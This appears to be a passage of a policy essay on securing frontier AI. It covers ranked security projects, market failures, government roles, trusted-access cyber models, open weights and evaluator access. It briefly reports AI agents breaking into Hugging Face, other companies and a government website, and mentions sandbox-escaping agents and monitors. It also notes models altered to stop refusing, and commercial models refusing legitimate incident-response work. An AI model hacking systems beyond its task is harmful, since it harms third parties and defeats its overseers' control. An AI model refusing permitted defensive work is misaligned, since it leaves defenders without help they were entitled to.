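|---|---|---|
| **Highest importance** | | |
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Permission systems for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| **Highest cost-effectiveness** | | |
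| A public collection of security tools and guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Ways to audit AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-level red teams | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Plans for responding to AI security incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| A framework for managing the risks of AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |

The most important projects need governments or expensive engineering, while the most cost-effective ones are mostly documents and procedures that a small team could write. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives a combined figure for effort and crowding, which is about 4 for the public collection and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing, which many organisations are already working on. Crowded fields can still have essential gaps. For example, no confidential chip on sale reliably withstands an attacker who can open the server.

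The order within the top five means little. If one of 14 experts had given secure code a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14), enough to move it from fifth place to first. The researchers also recruited participants largely through their professional networks.

Some authors could profit from the paper's recommendations, and they disclose this. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to frontier developers and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo also own part of the company. Auditing methods and red-team specifications have the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores, and both would enlarge Irregular's market. The paper also recommends tools for monitoring AI agents, and Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes them.

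RAND, whose researchers are among the authors, had reviewers with no financial interest check the method and recommendations for bias. The importance scores came from the workshop, though Irregular's staff helped design it. The experts disagreed more than average about the importance of both auditing and red-teaming. They agreed more closely about confidential computing than about almost any other project, so its high rating is easier to trust.

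### Small gains in timing

A ranking is useful only if deliberate effort can change when tools arrive. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the general case that it can in *AI Tools for Existential Security*. Forethought is concerned with risks to humanity's survival, and expects AI progress to produce both dangerous capabilities and tools that protect against them. It argues that people can partly choose the order in which these arrive, so speeding up the protective tools even slightly could be crucial.

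Suppose AI agents that can escape from ordinary sandboxes arrive in month 12, and a monitor that can reliably stop them would arrive in month 14. If a project brings the monitor forward by three months, it is ready in month 11, before the agents arrive. Bringing forward sealed hardware due in month 40 by the same three months would achieve less, because it would only shorten the developer's exposure from 28 months to 25.

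Forethought describes three ways to get a tool sooner. People can prepare the data and surrounding software so that the tool works as soon as a sufficiently capable model exists. They can build the interface and win over users in advance. They can also persuade whoever controls large amounts of computing power to use it for protective research early. For example, a developer that wants an AI to watch for insider theft could improve its logs and stage test thefts now, then try each new model on them the day it comes out. These steps do not require agreement among competitors, though delaying a dangerous capability may.

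The argument has limits in security because some defensive tools also help attackers. A system that finds flaws in a company's own code can find them in other people's, so developing it faster may also make attacks possible sooner. Egress limits, enclaves and signed records are much less useful to an attacker. Hardware and buildings may also gain more from an early start than software does. Better models will write better monitors with little help, but designing a tamper-resistant enclosure or vetting hundreds of employees takes years, and better models are unlikely to speed up that work nearly as much.

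### What companies will buy anyway

One argument against promoting these tools is that companies have every reason to buy them anyway. There is good evidence for this. Google sells an AI that investigates alerts, NVIDIA sells confidential chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assigned large teams to repair their own code. The market works well where many ordinary companies need the same thing.

| Tool | Buyers besides frontier developers | Supply today | What is still missing |
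|---|---|---|---|
| AI that finds software flaws | Any company that writes software | Several products | Repairs to volunteer-run software |
| AI that investigates alerts | Any large company | Several products | Tests against patient insiders |
| Confidential chips | Companies with private data | On sale | Resistance to physical attack |
| Checks on a model's replies | Few | Research and in-house systems | A shared, well-tested version |
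| Secure weight module | Few | A proposal | Almost everything |
| Level 5 buildings | Governments | Designs and draft standards | Money, vetting and a first building |

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Sella Nevo for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives two reasons why the market will not supply the rest. (Sella Nevo, of RAND, is a senior author on *AI Security Priorities*; Omer Nevo is at Irregular.) First, companies bear only part of the harm from a break-in. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Second, developers compete so closely that one that spends heavily on security falls behind if the others do not.

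A company may turn down a security measure that is worth its price to the country as a whole. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model this year, and that a measure costing $1 billion would halve that chance. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and the rest of the country $50 billion. The measure would save the company $250 million on average (0.05 × $5 billion), so the company would decline to buy it. The same measure would save the country as a whole $2.75 billion on average.

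The result depends on how much the company stands to lose. Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If a theft cut that by 5 per cent, the loss would be $65 billion, and the same measure would be worth $3.25 billion to the company alone. Self-interest may therefore justify much more protection than the largest developers have. The argument based on harm the company doesn't pay for is stronger for smaller developers and for dormant backdoors, which people may never trace to the company.

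Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could bring a developer to level 3 within about a year and to level 4 within two or three. Level 5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies, because no company can run its own counterintelligence service. Counting from the paper's publication, that would be July 2031 at the earliest, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

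### Developers, specialists and shared projects

Developers are the obvious candidates to build most of these tools because they know their own systems, can test a tool on real traffic, and in some cases have models that nobody else may use. But the engineers who could build the defences are often building the next model. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

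The accompanying delay of at least six weeks sacrifices a lot of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to carry out well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. If that pace holds, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. Amodei intends to extend the delay if he is not satisfied in January. Security is only part of the reason for the delay, which is also meant to allow time to improve the model's alignment.

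Investors did not seem to object. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward security, because many things move a share price, especially less than two weeks after a company joins the stock market. But it counts against the assumption that investors always punish delay. The company had also just raised $81 billion from its share sale, so it is probably limited less by money than by skilled people and time.

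Amodei thinks competition can improve security as well as undermine it. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that candidates can see, such as publishing risk reports, but it is less likely to work for an egress cap or a key service, whose quality outsiders cannot judge. Amodei himself writes, in a passage thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

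A legal minimum for security would reduce the competitive disadvantage of adopting strong protections first. Gekker and colleagues suggest common security requirements for all leading developers, tax incentives, government purchases that depend on a verified security level, and legal protection for companies that follow best practice. Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. American law does not bind Chinese developers, so a legal minimum would level competition only among the companies it covers.

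Specialist firms can spread the cost of a tool over several customers, and what they learn from an attack on one customer can protect the others, but a single mistake can also affect several customers. Irregular supplied the test environments behind Anthropic's incidents, and Meta announced in August that a misconfiguration in a test run by the same firm had let one of Meta's models break into another company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Developers should therefore do their own checks of a supplier's environment, and the field would be safer with several suppliers. Auditors paid by the companies they audit also have a reason to be lenient.

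Philanthropists and open-source projects are best placed to provide things that everybody needs but that are hard to sell. Gekker and colleagues think one person or a small team could start the public collection of tools and guidance, as long as each entry shows when it was last reviewed. Donors could also pay for a shared program that checks a model's replies for hidden data, or for early research on a secure weight module. Model-signing software shows that companies will contribute to a shared standard. But volunteer maintainers already struggle to keep up with reported flaws, so donors should pay for years of upkeep as well as the first version.

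### What only governments can do

Intelligence agencies know which companies foreign spies are targeting and how, and much of this is secret. Governments can also run deep background checks, order counterintelligence investigations and threaten sanctions. The experts therefore rated a deterrence strategy and the sharing of threat intelligence above every technical tool. Gekker and colleagues propose that the United States decide in advance how it would respond to theft of model weights or sabotage of AI infrastructure. Most of the plan would stay secret, with a short public statement to deter rival states. They note that no office is currently responsible for this. However, a rival could learn what is worth stealing from an explicit list of protected targets.

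Nevo's 2025 essay proposes a national sprint towards level 5, led by the White House over two or three years. It would prepare the tools without forcing anybody to use them, so that the country could raise its defences quickly if a model became strategically important. The work would fall to several agencies:

- The National Security Agency would help companies audit their code, and DARPA would develop easier methods of formal verification.
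- Cybersecurity and counterintelligence agencies would design background checks for AI staff.
- The National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months as an exercise, using unpublished flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' login details.
- The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would build small pilot data centres that run finished models, followed by full-scale ones.

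The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them, as contractors do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Starting with small centres for finished models is sensible, partly because they could protect a model found to be dangerous only after training.

The plan depends on agencies that may not have the capacity to carry it out. Nevo assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government body that tests AI models, several tasks, including a feasibility study for the data centre. CAISI had no permanent leader in August 2026, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

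Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who raised that concern, later wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about the weights themselves. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story published in French translation, reports that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access them illegally, and for details of the companies' defences. He warned that Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead in AI all at once. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

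In April, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley sent questions to nine AI companies, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Banks's office, 2026). They asked how the companies vet staff and detect insider threats. They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many of them can access the model weights, as *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports. Counting employees by nationality is a crude way to find spies, since a state can recruit or blackmail people of any nationality.

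Letters like these can make security a concern for chief executives, but they provide no funding, and a full answer would be valuable to a spy. Classified briefings would work better, and would let lawmakers learn how many break-ins had been attempted, which outsiders currently cannot find out.

### Who may use the strongest defensive models

OpenAI restricts its strongest cyber models to trusted defenders because they could also help attackers break in. Security teams can apply through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to use GPT-Daybreak-Blue for authorised work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Brockman advises companies to get approval and practise with the model before they need it.

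In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's investigators had to reconstruct the attack from their logs, which meant giving an AI model large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. They first used leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the company's account, quoted by The Stack. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The investigators switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits AI with much of the work of detecting and analyzing the intrusion.

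Safeguards based only on the text of a request will keep making this mistake, because an investigator and an attacker may paste in the same code. A trusted-access programme also takes into account who is asking. Membership would probably have spared Hugging Face the refusals, but only if the company had joined before the attack. Even members may not want to send logs from a break-in to an outside provider, because the logs may contain passwords and private data.

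Users can also lose access to a closed model suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody within hours. More than 50 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a defined group of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June.

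Five senators objected to the episode in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They accepted that the concern might have been real, but argued that secret, case-by-case decisions would push customers towards Chinese models, which the US government cannot switch off. They asked for public criteria, named decision-makers and a way for companies to appeal. Their criticism also applies to private programmes. If OpenAI alone decides who counts as a trusted defender, small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software may struggle to qualify, though they need help as much as large companies do.

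Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The signatories argued that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to their attackers', according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed late, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

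Each position suits its supporters' businesses. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA earn money when other companies run open models on their computers and chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Open-weight models give attackers the same help as defenders, with no record of who uses them. Users can also remove the safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face listed under "abliterated", the term for models altered to stop refusing requests. The security company Mindgard took a week to get an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot to write bomb-making instructions and describe how to make the nerve agent sarin.

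Hugging Face's case is good evidence that defenders should have an open-weight model ready on their own machines. It does not show that developers should publish the weights of their strongest models, because an open model that was behind the frontier was good enough for the investigation. A security team can join a trusted-access programme and also keep an open model as a fallback in case the provider refuses or the government intervenes. A frontier developer has little need for either, because it can run its own models without customer safeguards, though it then has to watch them closely.

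### Secrecy against outside scrutiny

Security that protects a developer's secrets can also hide its bad practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the evaluators have received less than that, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Stricter security would limit their access further. For example, RAND's level 5 for algorithmic insights bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, but an evaluator who wants to trace a model's bad behaviour back to its training may need to see several.

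Giving evaluators access to secrets adds some risk of leaks. Six evaluators increase the number of possible leakers by 0.6 per cent if 1,000 employees can already see a secret, but by 30 per cent if only 20 can. This objection is therefore weak for most of a company's work and stronger for its best-kept secrets.

Outside scrutiny is a poor substitute for monitoring inside the companies. The Next Web pointed out in August 2026 that the companies themselves had disclosed every incident so far and that regulators had caught none. Google revealed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, KTVU reports, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The same month, the research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website. Their methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently say whose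 they were. Someone with access to OpenAI's logs could have checked whether the agents were OpenAI's.

A developer can protect its systems and still allow outside scrutiny if it plans for both. It can vet evaluators as thoroughly as it vets its staff and let them work inside the protected network, where they can read records and run tests without taking anything out. Their reports would leave through the same gateway as other data. The company needs the right to remove real secrets from a report, but it should not be the only judge of what counts as one. A cleared official or another evaluator could settle disputes. Attestation could also let an outsider confirm which program ran on a server without seeing the weights.

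### Who gains from strong security

Security requirements can also strengthen the companies that already lead. If every developer had to build a level 5 data centre, the few that could raise tens of billions of dollars would face no new competitors. A government that owned the centres and chose who could use them would gain great power over the technology. The senators' complaint about non-public requirements suggests how it might use that power. Countries without such centres would depend on the decisions of countries that had them.

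Weak security would not spread the benefits more fairly. A state that steals a model has no reason to share it, and a criminal group has even less. A company that chooses to publish its weights can at least test the model first and decide what to release, but it loses that choice if the weights are stolen.

Governments can reduce the concentration of AI development by tying security requirements to what a model can do, so that a university or start-up training a modest model does not have to meet rules written for the frontier. Published standards and open-source tools lower the cost for everyone who does have to meet those rules. Governments could also build secure data centres and rent space to any developer that meets public criteria, so that the cost of security does not shut out smaller companies. Such a centre would be a more tempting target than any single company's, because one break-in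 could expose several developers' models. Each tenant would therefore need its own keys and its own isolated part of the building.
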